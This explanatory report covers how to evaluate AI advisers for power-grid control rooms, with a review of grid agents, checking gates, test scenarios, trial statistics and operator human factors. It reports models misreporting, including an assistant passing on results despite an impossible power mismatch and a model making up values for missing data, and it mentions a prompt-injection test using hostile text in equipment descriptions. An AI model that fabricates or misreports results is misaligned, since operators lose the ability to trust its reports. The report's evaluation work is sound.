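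The best-known system of this kind for grid operations is probably GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) describe one AI agent that finds the cheapest way to run the power plants within the grid's limits and another that studies outages. Both must take every number from a solver. An Argonne feature story, also titled *GridMind*, describes an additional agent that uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and look for equipment that could fail, which is close to one of PNNL's examples for AWS's tools. Argonne calls the system a "reasoning co-pilot" for operators.

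Jin and colleagues tested it with six language models on standard grids of up to 300 buses. On the 118-bus grid, all six solved the cost problem every time. They were then asked to name the five most critical lines and the worst overload that losing one of them would cause. Five models named the same lines and gave a worst overload of 137 percent. GPT-5 Mini differed on one line and gave 165 percent.

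The models used the same solver and grid, so the difference presumably came from their queries to the solver or their interpretation of its output. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the others missed. If so, five of the six models understated the danger. Jin and colleagues also say they had no reference answer, but a program could have produced one by simulating all 186 outages.

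In GridMind's own log, the solver reported success on the 118-bus grid with 4,242 megawatts of demand and only 3,868 megawatts of generation. A grid without imports cannot run on less power than it uses. The assistant pointed out the gap of about 374 megawatts and suggested that the two totals might use different scales. GridMind is designed to start a repair when an answer has a large power mismatch, before the assistant interprets it, but here the assistant went on to report costs, voltages and line loadings. Kibaek Kim, one of GridMind's developers, says in Argonne's story that all results "are verified before they're shared with the user", but the log suggests that this verification was incomplete.

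Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Sarajevo have since tested a similar system, AgentiGrid, on an artificial 200-bus grid modeled on Illinois. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked four language models to find the most critical single-line outages. All four found the line whose loss would raise costs most, by 21.6 percent. Two other outages were more serious because they left the solver with no workable way to run the grid. Three models found only one of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found neither.

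Here too, the models were at fault rather than the solver, because they chose which outages to try and stopped too early. Konjicija and Peleš think the models also put cost first because the instructions mentioned it before feasibility. A basic power flow on this grid takes about 0.02 seconds, and at that speed an ordinary program could check all 246 lines and transformers in about five seconds. A single call to a language model takes 20 to 30 seconds. The optimisation in this test is slower than a basic power flow, but there is still little reason to let a language model choose which single outages to check.

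Simultaneous outages are a better test of judgment because there are too many combinations to try them all. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a 39-bus grid with 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and had to find the 20 worst. GPT-5.5 found 30 percent of them on average, with large differences between runs, and three smaller models found between 1 and 8 percent. A simple rule that tried the most heavily loaded lines first found 52 percent. GPT-5.5 could have used that rule, since one of its tools ranked lines by loading. The test used the linear equations, with no voltage limits or reactive power, so it was easier than a full security study in that respect.

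Language models do better when they can test a remedy and try again. In another experiment, Rojas and colleagues gave an agent 39 faulty cases on grids of 14 to 57 buses, with overloads, bad voltages or no solution at all. The agent could change generation, switch equipment or cut load, and it ran a power flow after each attempt. It fully repaired 17 cases, while the same model with one attempt and no solver fully repaired 3. Its success rate fell from 62 percent on the smallest grid to 23 percent on the largest. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may well do better.

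In *RestoreBench*, Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 46 cases from each of two grids in which the power flow calculation did not converge. The models had to find the cause and fix it by adjusting generator voltages, transformers or devices such as capacitor banks. Agents that could consult the solver as they worked generally did better than models that had to propose all their steps at once. Teams of agents cost more than single agents and did not consistently do better. The researchers ran each combination only once, and their definition of success left out voltage limits, so a repaired case could still have voltages that an operator would have to correct.

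These results are a reason for tests in Richland to measure more than whether every number came from a solver. That standard is reachable, and most of these systems come close to it, but an operator also needs to know that the model ran the solver on the outage that matters. PNNL would need to check the same thing if it tested AWS's control room "co-operator", which runs thousands of simulated studies.

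### Gates that check every proposal

A gate takes that choice away from the language model. The model proposes an action, and a separate program tests it the same way every time. For the staged return of load, the program could add the next block to a copy of the current network model, run an AC power flow for the intact grid and for each single outage, and compare the results with the limits. If the action passed, the program would show the advice to the operator. Otherwise, it would return the advice to the language model with the name of the overloaded line. On the triangle, it would reject the fifth block regardless of the language model's justification.

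Rojas and colleagues describe a gate with two kinds of test. The first checks whether the solver's result stays within the grid's limits, and the second checks whether the numbers in the model's text match that result. If either test fails, the system reports the failure instead of giving an answer. The second test is needed because a model can run the right study and then misreport the result.

eGridGPT, a 2024 design from the laboratory now called NLR, proposed checking a language model's output on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. It did not describe any mechanism for blocking unchecked actions, according to *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026). The assistant presented in that paper has such a mechanism and completed 93.7 percent of its tasks on a model of the Greek grid.

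A gate catches only the errors it tests for. If it used RestoreBench's definition of success, it would let through advice that left voltages too low. The program can also contain mistakes. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, built automatic checkers for 41 kinds of engineering task, from relay settings to restoring service. They recalculate the physical quantities and ignore the agent's explanation, because a wrong relay setting can come with an eloquent justification. When every agent failed the same task, Trashchenkov also examined the task and its checker, and found an error in one checker that earlier tests had missed. The best agents scored close to the maximum, but the problems were small and self-contained, and none of the checkers ran a full grid simulator.

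A gate also cannot find a good plan, so it can reject one bad proposal after another while the operator waits. It makes more sense to have the model look for a plan using a solver, then have the gate check that plan independently. The gate would work just as well if conventional optimisation software looked for the plan instead.

### Networks trained with physical constraints

Instead of checking answers afterwards, engineers can try to build the physics into a neural network. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, a review, call this physics-informed learning. In one common form, training minimises

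error on the examples + w × (power-balance mismatch)²

where w sets how heavily a violation of physics counts. Suppose the network predicts that 190 megawatts reach the data center in the triangle by the direct line and 100 by the other path. Ten of the 300 megawatts are missing, so training adds a penalty of 100 × w and pushes the network towards flows that add up.

A trained network can estimate flows very quickly, so it is attractive for screening millions of combinations of outages. But the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The network may also do badly on a grid that differs from its training examples, such as one with several lines out for maintenance. Its estimates can also balance perfectly and still be wrong, because 150 megawatts on each path adds up to 300, just as the correct split does.

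In PowerAgentBench-SS, Mylonas and colleagues treat such networks as tools for narrowing a search, and a physical calculation confirms whatever the agent reports. This is sensible, but it protects against false alarms better than against missed dangers, because a dangerous outage that the network marks as harmless may never reach the solver.

PNNL's remark about training a tool in how electricity flows could refer to this method. It could also mean training a language model on engineering texts, which would teach it the terms for power flow but not penalize it for getting the flows wrong.

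### What a correct solver can miss

A solver calculates power flows from the network model it is given, even if that model doesn't match the real grid. Suppose a breaker on the line from bus 1 to bus 2 is open, but the model shows it closed. The solver reports 200 megawatts on the direct line and 100 on the other path. In reality, the direct line carries all 300 and is already overloaded, and losing it would cut off the data center. Meng and colleagues list wrong connections and mixed-up units among the errors that can pass from the code into an engineer's conclusions.

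Limits can also be wrong. If the records overstated the rating of the triangle's lines by 20 percent, they would list it as 300 megawatts, and a linear check would approve the full data center. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) warns that a gate will agree with the adviser if both use the same faulty records. It cites a test in which a gate's unsafe acceptances rose to 30 percent when line ratings were 20 percent too high.

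Old measurements cause the same trouble more quickly. Suppose a check takes 40 seconds and finds the grid secure, based on a reading of 200 megawatts at a data center. If a training job starts during the check and raises demand to 300 megawatts within a fraction of a second, the answer is wrong by the time the operator sees it. Running the check every minute, instead of every 30 minutes as NERC requires, would not prevent this. Checking the largest demand that the site is allowed to reach would be safer, although it means reserving capacity that the site may not use.

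A model can also give the solver the wrong problem. Konjicija and Peleš asked their four models to lower costs by adjusting the output of generators on a grid that was already running as cheaply as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that they could not improve on it. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched some generators off, which was a different problem, and reported savings of 37 and 35 percent. Their calculations could be correct, but the savings were possible because the grid had a lot of spare generation running, which an operator might be keeping in case a power plant failed.

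A gate that checked only line flows and voltages could approve such a plan. The gate would also need a rule about reserves, and the display would have to show the operator exactly which problem the solver had solved. The word "secure" is dangerous for the same reason. On the triangle, the 300-megawatt load could be called secure because the intact grid can serve it, even though it fails the N-1 test.

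Finally, power flow describes a grid that has settled down. Meng and colleagues stress that it cannot establish whether the grid will stay stable after a disturbance. It does not show growing oscillations, or frequency rising too fast in a small island. Engineers need a dynamic simulator for that, which calculates how the grid changes from moment to moment. AI agents have been used less for these studies, and *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, describes their use in this area as "still at early stage".

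In the triangle example, a short circuit on the direct line would make the voltage dip before the breakers removed the line. If the data center then switched to its batteries, the remaining lines would carry nothing, and the operator would first face surplus generation and high voltage. The overload predicted by the N-1 check would appear only when the data center reconnected. A control room could prepare for both cases by simulating each outage twice, once with the data center connected and once without it. But it would need a proven model of the site's protection to know which case to expect, and Cheerla found none.

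## Setting up a test in a simulated control room

The EIOC occupied a single room when PNNL opened it in 2006. An early PNNL brochure offered it to utilities for research, for operator training and as a backup. The center has since moved to another building, with two control rooms and two video walls, each 40 feet wide and 10 feet tall. PNNL can set up the rooms as different organisations, such as a transmission operator and a reliability coordinator, and study how they work together. That would suit simulating an event like the one in July 2026, when Dominion and PJM both had to respond.

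The operators in these rooms use a GE energy management system of a kind common in the industry. It connects to PRIME, a testbed in which simulators stand in for the real grid. When an operator raises a generator's output, the operator sees the simulated grid respond in real time. A poor decision can make the next one harder, as on the real grid. This is useful for testing an AI adviser, because the test team can carry out its advice and watch what happens.

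*Shaping Tomorrow's Grid* (Hyder and Maharjan, 2026) shows PRIME running a 110-bus transmission grid joined to a 123-bus local distribution grid. In one scenario, a generator trips and automatic generation control raises output at other plants. In another, the control room loses contact with a device that sends data from a substation. The simulation advances in steps of 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond ramp in demand would cover at least five steps.

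PRIME has limits that affect data center tests. It tracks the size and timing of the voltage wave on the transmission grid and calculates the full wave only on the distribution grid. PNNL's published data center models need the full wave, so they would need adapting to work on the transmission grid, where a very large site connects. Larger test grids were also hard to set up, as Becejac, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in *PRIME*. The testbed can now handle a few thousand buses, according to PNNL's *PRIME Testbed for Transmission and Distribution Co-Simulation*.

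### What "hybrid cloud" could mean

PNNL has promised a "secure, operations-grade hybrid-cloud Amazon environment" but has given no design. The best clue is PRIME, whose top layer already consists of applications in AWS's cloud that receive data from the energy management system. AWS's new tools could be more applications of this kind. The simulated grid would then run in Richland, while the language model would run in an Amazon data center and send its advice back to the operator's screen. Alternatively, part of the tool could run in Richland and keep working when the connection fails. "Operations-grade" may mean that the environment must be as dependable as a control room's other systems, and "secure" presumably refers to who can read the data and send commands.

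Where the tool runs affects what the test has to cover. If it runs entirely in the cloud, a storm that cuts the communication lines could leave the operator without its advice just when they need it.

PNNL does not appear to have published a test protocol either. Its webinars marking the EIOC's anniversary covered PRIME, wildfires and a separate set of AI agents called Grid Sentinels, but none was about the AWS project. A protocol could still come out of related work. PNNL's *Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center* lists "identifying evaluation requirements for emerging technologies" among the center's activities, and PNNL is designing a national testbed with three other laboratories. The four laboratories invited industry to Argonne National Laboratory's *Control Room of the Future Testbed Workshop* in Chicago in May.

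### Fixing the task and the pass marks

The aims PNNL announced, such as better situational awareness and a more resilient grid, are too broad to score. The test team would have to turn them into tasks with a clear start, a time limit and answers it can mark right or wrong. For the staged return of load, the tool could receive the grid's readings, the written procedure and a list of data centers waiting to reconnect. Within a minute, it would have to recommend which block of load to reconnect next or recommend waiting. It would also have to list every limit the grid would exceed after losing any single element, which would test one part of situational awareness. The amount of load back in service after an hour without violations would be a reasonable measure of resilience.

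The team should then freeze the tool, including the language model, its instructions and the translated rules. A cloud company can replace a model at any time, and the test results may not hold for the new one. Mylonas and colleagues ran their assistant for the Greek grid with four language models under identical instructions, and the share of completed tasks ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 percent. When they raised the setting for output randomness from 0 to 0.7, the main model chose the right tool for 91.9 percent of requests, down from 96.8 percent.

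The team has to set pass marks before it sees the results. A team that picks its measure afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the system look good, as soundness did for AWS's service. The team might require, for example, no harmful advice in 300 unseen scenarios, approval of at least half of the good advice, and 95 percent of answers within a minute. The right numbers depend on the task.

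PNNL says its experts will both develop and evaluate the tools with AWS. That is normal in early research but a poor arrangement for a final test. One of the other laboratories could write the unseen scenarios and score the results.

### Building the scenarios

**A data center disconnection.** The test can follow the July 2024 event, from the six voltage dips to the hours during which most of the 1,500 megawatts stayed disconnected. In variations, the load could return within half an hour, or only some of the sites could disconnect. The team should trigger the disconnection at a chosen moment instead of relying on a model of the data centers, because no such model has proved reliable. The team also has to represent the rest of the interconnection, for example as one very large generator. Otherwise frequency would rise far faster than it did in 2024, and the operators would face a different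 emergency.

In a **wildfire shutoff**, the tool has to recommend which lines to switch off as the fire approaches, and in what order. The remaining lines must stay within their limits, and hospitals must keep power. PNNL has much of what it needs for this. In October, its researchers presented a way to combine wildfire risk data with grid models, simulate cascading outages and plan shutoffs.

In a storm scenario, lines fail one after another and the forecast changes. A good adviser would have to abandon an earlier plan when the storm changes course. A PNNL program called EGRASS already simulates the damage natural disasters do to a grid and helps set recovery priorities.

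**False measurements.** PRIME's lost-contact scenario leaves a gap in the data, which software can easily detect. A reading that freezes at a normal value is harder to detect, as is an open breaker that appears closed. The team could also hide instructions in the data, as Mylonas and colleagues did by placing hostile text in the descriptions of grid equipment. Their software treated the text as data and took no unauthorised action.

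Two events might overlap, such as data centers disconnecting after a wildfire shutoff has already removed two lines. Advice from five minutes earlier would then be based on outdated grid conditions. The time between the events matters as much as which events are combined, so the team should vary both.

The team also needs shifts in which nothing goes wrong and the best advice is to do nothing. Without them, a tool that constantly recommends action could do well in the test.

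Some scenarios must contain errors that only one kind of check can catch. In one, restoring a block of load would be physically harmless but would break a rule because the supervisor has not approved it. In another, the block would have every approval but would overload a line. Without scenarios in which the model is likely to break a written rule, the test could not show any benefit from the logic checks.

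The developers should see perhaps half of the scenarios, and the unseen half should contain different situations, not just different numbers. Mylonas and colleagues generated their 118 tasks from templates, which left 87 distinct requests, and all twelve of their multi-step tasks used the same two tools in the same order. The model they had used during development did best of the four, and they caution that the comparison measures how well each model fits their system, not how capable it is. If PNNL tested AWS's control room "co-operator", the unseen scenarios would have to stay out of the training simulator that Wang shows connected to it, because that simulator replays events.

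### Four versions to compare

A trial that compared AWS's complete tool with today's control room could show that the package helps. It could not show whether the neuro-symbolic part had anything to do with it, because a language model or a power-flow solver might deserve all the credit. Finding that out takes four versions, which researchers call arms:

| Arm | What it contains | What the comparison shows |
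|---|---|---|
| Usual tools | Energy management system, contingency analysis, written procedures | The standard that the others have to beat |
| Model alone | Usual tools plus a language model with the same data and procedures | Whether the model's advice helps or harms |
| Model and solver | The same, but the model can run power-flow studies | What calculation adds |
| Model, solver and logic | The same, with logical checks against the written rules | What formal reasoning adds |

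The last three arms need the same language model, instructions, data and display. PNNL describes the added knowledge as an understanding of physics, so it might also count the model with a solver as neuro-symbolic. The label doesn't matter here because the test evaluates each part separately.

PNNL may be able to build the solver arm from its own software. At a 2026 panel, PNNL researcher Alex Anderson described agents that look for overloads and bad voltages, call power-flow solvers, and rerun contingency analysis on the action they recommend. This account comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, who works for a company that sells AI to system operators. Argonne's GridMind has a similar design, and Jin and colleagues report that its instructions to the language model include "Never fabricate solver outputs".

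The three arms with a language model can run thousands of times without an operator. The arm with the usual tools needs either an operator or a program that follows the written procedure using conventional optimisation software. Such a program could be a serious competitor. When Mylonas and colleagues replaced their language model with simple rules for choosing tools, the system still completed 82.2 percent of its tasks, compared with 94.1 percent for the full version.

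They also tested the model without the software that controlled it, and the completion rate fell to 29.1 percent. This exaggerates the difference, because four of the ten task categories required a type of response that only the software could produce. On ordinary requests, the rate was 47.3 percent with the model alone and 92.5 percent with the full version. PNNL should write criteria that every arm of its test could meet.

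Each arm should be tested on the same scenarios, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose the arm with only a solver gives harmful advice in 12 of 300 scenarios, and the arm with logic checks does so in only 4 of those 12, removing eight errors and adding none. If the checks made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be an improvement or a new error, and the chance that all eight would be improvements is 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent. Now suppose the checks remove eight errors but cause four new ones, perhaps because their feedback leads the model to make good plans worse. A result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 19 percent of the time, so the team could not conclude much from it.

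### What to measure

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice approved | The tool presents an action as safe, and carrying it out breaks a limit or a safety rule |
| Violations missed | The grid exceeds a limit, or would after a single outage, and the tool does not report it |
| Good advice withheld | The model proposes a correct action, but a check rejects it or leaves it undecided |
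| Delay | Time from the event to checked advice on the screen |
| Behaviour during failures | What the tool displays when data or the cloud link is missing, late or wrong |

In a simulation, the team knows the true state of the grid, so the scoring program can use the real values even if the energy management system receives false readings. The program should try each recommendation on a copy of the simulated grid, using a different solver from the tool's own, and then simulate every single-component outage. It also needs explicit limits. Rojas and colleagues count a voltage outside 95 to 105 percent of normal, or a line above 100 percent of its rating, as a violation. Real utilities use similar limits. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, quotes an operator who did not like to see a 230-kilovolt system go above 241, or about 105 percent.

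The team should report harmful advice both as a share of all scenarios and as a share of all approved advice, because a measure like AWS's soundness gives only the first.

Missed violations are easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. Khuhro reports that when someone at the panel asked how to test for them, the answers included comparing the AI with classical methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. The comparison is sound, but a person is a weak defence against an omission, especially if the tool is meant to spare that person from reading everything else. The score should also count answers to the wrong question. The Greek assistant reported only genuine numbers, but in 11 of 310 runs on ordinary requests it looked up the wrong thing, such as solar output instead of wind, or the wrong hour.

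When judging delay, the slowest answers matter more than the average. With one user, the Greek assistant typically answered in 1.9 seconds, and 95 percent of its answers took no more than 3.3 seconds. With eight users at once, those figures rose to 6.9 and 11.8 seconds, and two of 120 requests timed out. That system used a small model on a single graphics card, so AWS's service might handle simultaneous requests much better. But several operators would ask for help at once during a large disturbance, and the test should reproduce that.

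To test failures, the team could cut the cloud link before the operator asks a question, while the tool is checking its answer, and after the advice has appeared. In the first two cases, the display should clearly show that no checked advice is available. The last case is the most dangerous because the operator can still read a recommendation that the tool can no longer update. In the Greek system, an operator's permission for an action expires after 300 seconds by default, but both waves of the July 2026 disconnection would fit within that time. Advice should therefore also expire when the grid changes significantly, and control-room software would have to enforce this without the cloud.

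When Mylonas and colleagues removed the controlling software, the model made up values in all 30 runs in which the data did not exist. With the software in place, it made up none. No missing reading was reported as zero, and no power flow that failed to converge was reported as having no violations.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a tool fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing such a clean record is

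p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper limit. For large n it is close to 3/n.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | about 15% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The first row corresponds to the 18 wrong answers in AWS's airline study. The vetted rules approved none of them, but a checker that approves one wrong answer in seven could also get that result by chance.

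Even 300 trials are not many for a control room. A tool that gives advice ten times a day, and is harmful 1 percent of the time, will give harmful advice once every ten days on average. To show with the same confidence that this happens less than once a year, the team would need about 11,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed. For example, showing a rate below 1 percent takes 299 trials with no failures but 473 with one. The team has to fix the number in advance, because if it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, it can eventually get that result by luck.

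The trials also have to include enough wrong answers from the language model to test the checks. If the model's advice is wrong in one scenario out of ten, 300 scenarios will produce only about 30 wrong answers. Even if the checks catch all 30, the upper limit on the share of wrong answers they approve is still about 10 percent. The team could plant more errors, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

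Repeating a scenario does not solve the problem. A language model that handles a particular disconnection correctly will probably do so again, because the grid, the data and the instructions are the same. If its answers never vary, 300 runs of that scenario contain as much information as one. A common rough correction is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ expresses how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 scenarios, ten runs of each and ρ at 0.9, the 300 runs are worth about 33 independent trials. A clean record then puts the upper limit near 9 percent instead of 1 percent.

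Mylonas and colleagues report that their four safety rules held in all 590 runs of their main test, which by the formula would put the upper limit at about 0.5 percent. But the runs were five repetitions of 118 tasks, and they acknowledge that the repetitions are not independent. Counting each task once raises the limit to 2.5 percent. Engineers can inspect the ordinary code that enforces the rules, which is a better reason to trust them than the statistics. The statistics matter more for a language model's judgment, which nobody can inspect in the same way.

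Repeating each scenario is still worthwhile for finding inconsistent answers. The team could run each one three times and count the scenario as failed if any run fails.

A good overall average can also hide a weakness in one kind of scenario. If only three of the 300 scenarios combine two events, success in all three still leaves an upper limit of 63 percent on the failure rate for that kind. Testing all five kinds to the 1 percent level takes 1,500 different scenarios, or 4,500 runs for the three arms with a language model. At half an hour each in real time, those runs would take 94 days nonstop. Most would therefore have to use faster simulations without operators, with a smaller sample run in PRIME's control rooms. Hyder and Maharjan describe software that converts grid models automatically and produces ready-to-run scenarios, which would help. Creating 300 truly different wildfire scenarios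 on one 110-bus grid would be harder, and the team would probably need several grids.

### What a simulation leaves out

All these limits apply only to the mix of scenarios in the test, and nobody has a list of what will happen to the real grid. Operators had not anticipated the disconnection of July 2024. A team writing scenarios a year earlier might well have left it out, and a tool could have passed every trial without being tested on the event that now seems the most obvious one to include. Operators and protection engineers could help by suggesting unusual cases, but they too can only suggest what they have seen or can imagine.

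Simulated data are also more consistent than real data. If the simulator and the energy management system share one network model, their line ratings and connections will all match, and a solver that uses the same model will look more reliable than it would at a utility. The team can add discrepancies of the kinds it knows about, but real recordings would include others. PNNL helped assemble two years of measurements from more than 500 phasor measurement units across the three main US grids. But its researchers had to harmonise the data from different utilities, which may have removed some of the flaws that would cause problems for an AI tool. A recording also doesn't change in response to an operator's actions, so it can test whether a tool recognises an event but not whether its advice would have worked.

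Operators in a test at the EIOC in Richland know that nobody will lose power if they are wrong, so they may follow a recommendation they would refuse at work, or experiment more freely than they would on a real grid. They also know they are in a test, so they will be watching for an emergency that might never come on an ordinary night shift.

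## Measuring whether the tool helps the operators

A tool that passes every technical test can still leave operators worse off, because they may misread its advice, ignore it, or stop looking at anything else. PNNL's announced aims are to improve operators' situational awareness, reduce their burden, and sort information without overloading them. In an older report, PNNL warned that new control room displays may increase an operator's workload.

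PNNL's human factors team, led by Fallon, divides situational awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing a change, such as the loss of 1,500 megawatts of load. Comprehension is understanding what the change means, in this case that data centers have switched to backup power and the surplus is raising frequency and voltage. Projection is anticipating what comes next, such as the load returning within half an hour and overloading a line.

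Workload is the effort and time pressure a task puts on a person. Lowering it does not always improve awareness. If software reads the alarms for an operator, the work gets easier, but the operator may know less about what the alarms contained.

### The alarm failure of August 2003

The 2003 blackout shows how operators can lose awareness of the grid without noticing. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the official interim report, describes what happened at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The utility's control room received its last valid alarm at 2:14 p.m., and then the alarm software stalled. The energy management system kept collecting data, but there was no separate alarm to warn operators that the alarm software had failed.

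By 2:54 the main server and its backup had both stopped. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds to refresh. Paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines. The computers paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were working again.

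Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major lines touched trees and failed. Neighbouring organisations telephoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators compared these reports with their own outdated information and discounted them. An operator first told the IT staff about the alarm problem at 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the last alarm arrived. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) says operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the alarm software. By 3:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The cascade began at 4:06.

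Something similar happened at MISO, the reliability coordinator for the region. An analyst switched off the state estimator's automatic trigger to fix a fault, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Together with a second fault, this left MISO without effective contingency analysis for most of the afternoon.

At FirstEnergy, operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. An AI tool that sorts alarms could lead operators to make the same mistake, because an empty list might mean either that nothing is wrong or that the tool has stopped. A trial should therefore freeze the tool without warning and measure how long operators take to notice.

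### Measuring awareness and workload

The most direct way to measure awareness is to stop the simulation without warning, hide the displays, ask the operators questions and compare their answers with the true state of the simulated grid. The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Asking FirstEnergy's operators "Which lines are out of service?" at 3:35 on the afternoon of the blackout would have exposed the problem there immediately.

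PNNL has used a looser version in training sessions with operators from four utilities. The trainer periodically asked what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, then rated the answers from 1 to 5. In a trial of an AI tool, whoever rates the answers should not know which operators had it. Fallon also reports that awareness alone did not capture the operators' thinking, because they moved quickly to strategy and to what might disrupt it. The questions should therefore include what the operator would do next, and what they would do if that failed.

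Having operators rate their own awareness after the exercise, as in the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), is easier than pausing the exercise to test them. But people cannot report what they do not know they missed, and FirstEnergy's operators might well have rated their awareness highly at 3 p.m. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) criticises both methods as static and retrospective. The criticism fits the ratings better than the pauses, which assess operators during an event.

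PNNL also plans to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = steps in both sequences / (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order / number of shared steps

Suppose the ideal sequence is alarm summary, grid diagram, generation, voltage, and an operator opens the alarm summary, generation, grid diagram and weather. Three steps match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3/5, or 60 percent. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order (other steps may come between them), so order accuracy is 67 percent. These scores are harder to interpret when an AI tool is available, because an operator who skips the voltage display may have obtained the reading from the tool or may have stopped thinking about voltage. Only the operator's answers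 to the questions can show which happened.

For workload, the usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales. Researchers gave it to reactor operators after simulated shifts in *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025), using the unweighted form:

workload = (mental demand + physical demand + time pressure + effort + (100 − performance) + frustration) / 6

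An operator who scores mental demand at 70, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 80, effort at 60, performance at 75 and frustration at 35 has an average workload of about 47. The average counts performance as 25 because a higher performance score means a lower workload. If an AI tool lowered time pressure from 80 to 50 but raised mental demand and frustration by 15 points each, because the operator had to work out whether to believe it, the average would not change. The team should therefore report each scale separately.

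Speed also matters, but only if the operator takes the right action. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, reaction time ran from the start of the fault until the participant took manual control of a valve, and response time ran from the start of the fault until the last adjustment to that valve. Someone who takes control of the valve quickly but takes a long time to finish adjusting it has a good reaction time and a poor response time. The researchers also split the participants into four equal groups and added alarm filtering, on-screen procedures and AI support one at a time, so comparing the last two groups isolates the AI's effect.

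### How advice can make decisions worse

| Problem | Example | How it would show in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | The operator reconnects a block of load that overloads a line | Operators given wrong advice make more errors than operators given none |
| Ignoring good advice | After several false warnings, the operator dismisses a correct one | Operators reject more correct advice after false warnings than before |
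| Losing skill | The operator can no longer plan a staged return of load alone | Operators do worse without the tool than before they began using it |
| Checking too much | The operator repeats the tool's study by hand | Workload and time to the right action rise even when the advice is correct |

Wrong advice from an AI can cause many errors even in an easy task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which people classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. The simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one type of sample. People with the AI misclassified 32 to 35 percent of these samples, compared with 4 percent for people working alone. Warning them that the AI could err made little difference at that stage. In a second phase, without the AI, the error rate was 15 percent for those who had been warned and 24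 percent for those who had not, compared with 6 percent for those who had worked alone. The participants were not trained operators, but the result is a reason to test operators again after removing the tool.

False warnings push operators the other way, toward ignoring the tool. If only one warning in twenty is real, an operator who ignores them all will be right 95 percent of the time. Control rooms already have too many alarms. Kroposki describes floods of 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. A tool that adds more warnings has to be right often enough that operators keep reading them.

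Loss of skill is the hardest of these problems to detect because it may take months. Amazu and colleagues point out that long periods of monitoring leave operators out of the loop until the automation fails and they suddenly have to take over. PNNL could not detect loss of skill in a few days in Richland. It would have to test the same operators without the tool, once before they started using it and again after several months.

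Suppose checking a recommendation takes one minute, and accepting it saves four minutes of other work. Checking ten recommendations then takes ten minutes, so the tool saves time only if the operator accepts at least three of them.

### Experiments with operators

The closest precedent took place in the EIOC itself. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ACAT, a neural network that recommends actions when contingency analysis finds a problem. The only participant was a research engineer with control room experience, who solved each scenario both with and without ACAT, on different days. He was slightly faster without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Early in the trials, his heart rate varied less with ACAT than without it, a sign of slightly greater mental load.

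The participant often disregarded ACAT's recommendations. ACAT used bus numbers where operators use substation names, so he would have had to translate its advice before acting on it, and some of the advice departed from normal operating practice. He rated the components of trust in ACAT between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale. One person cannot show how operators in general would respond, and he became faster as he got to know the simulated grid. But even one participant was enough to reveal the bus-number problem, which a technical benchmark would probably have missed.

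GridOptions, a tool at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and much of Germany's, did better. It uses optimisation to suggest ways of relieving overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators scored 90 out of 100 on a set of guided tasks, and their trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69.

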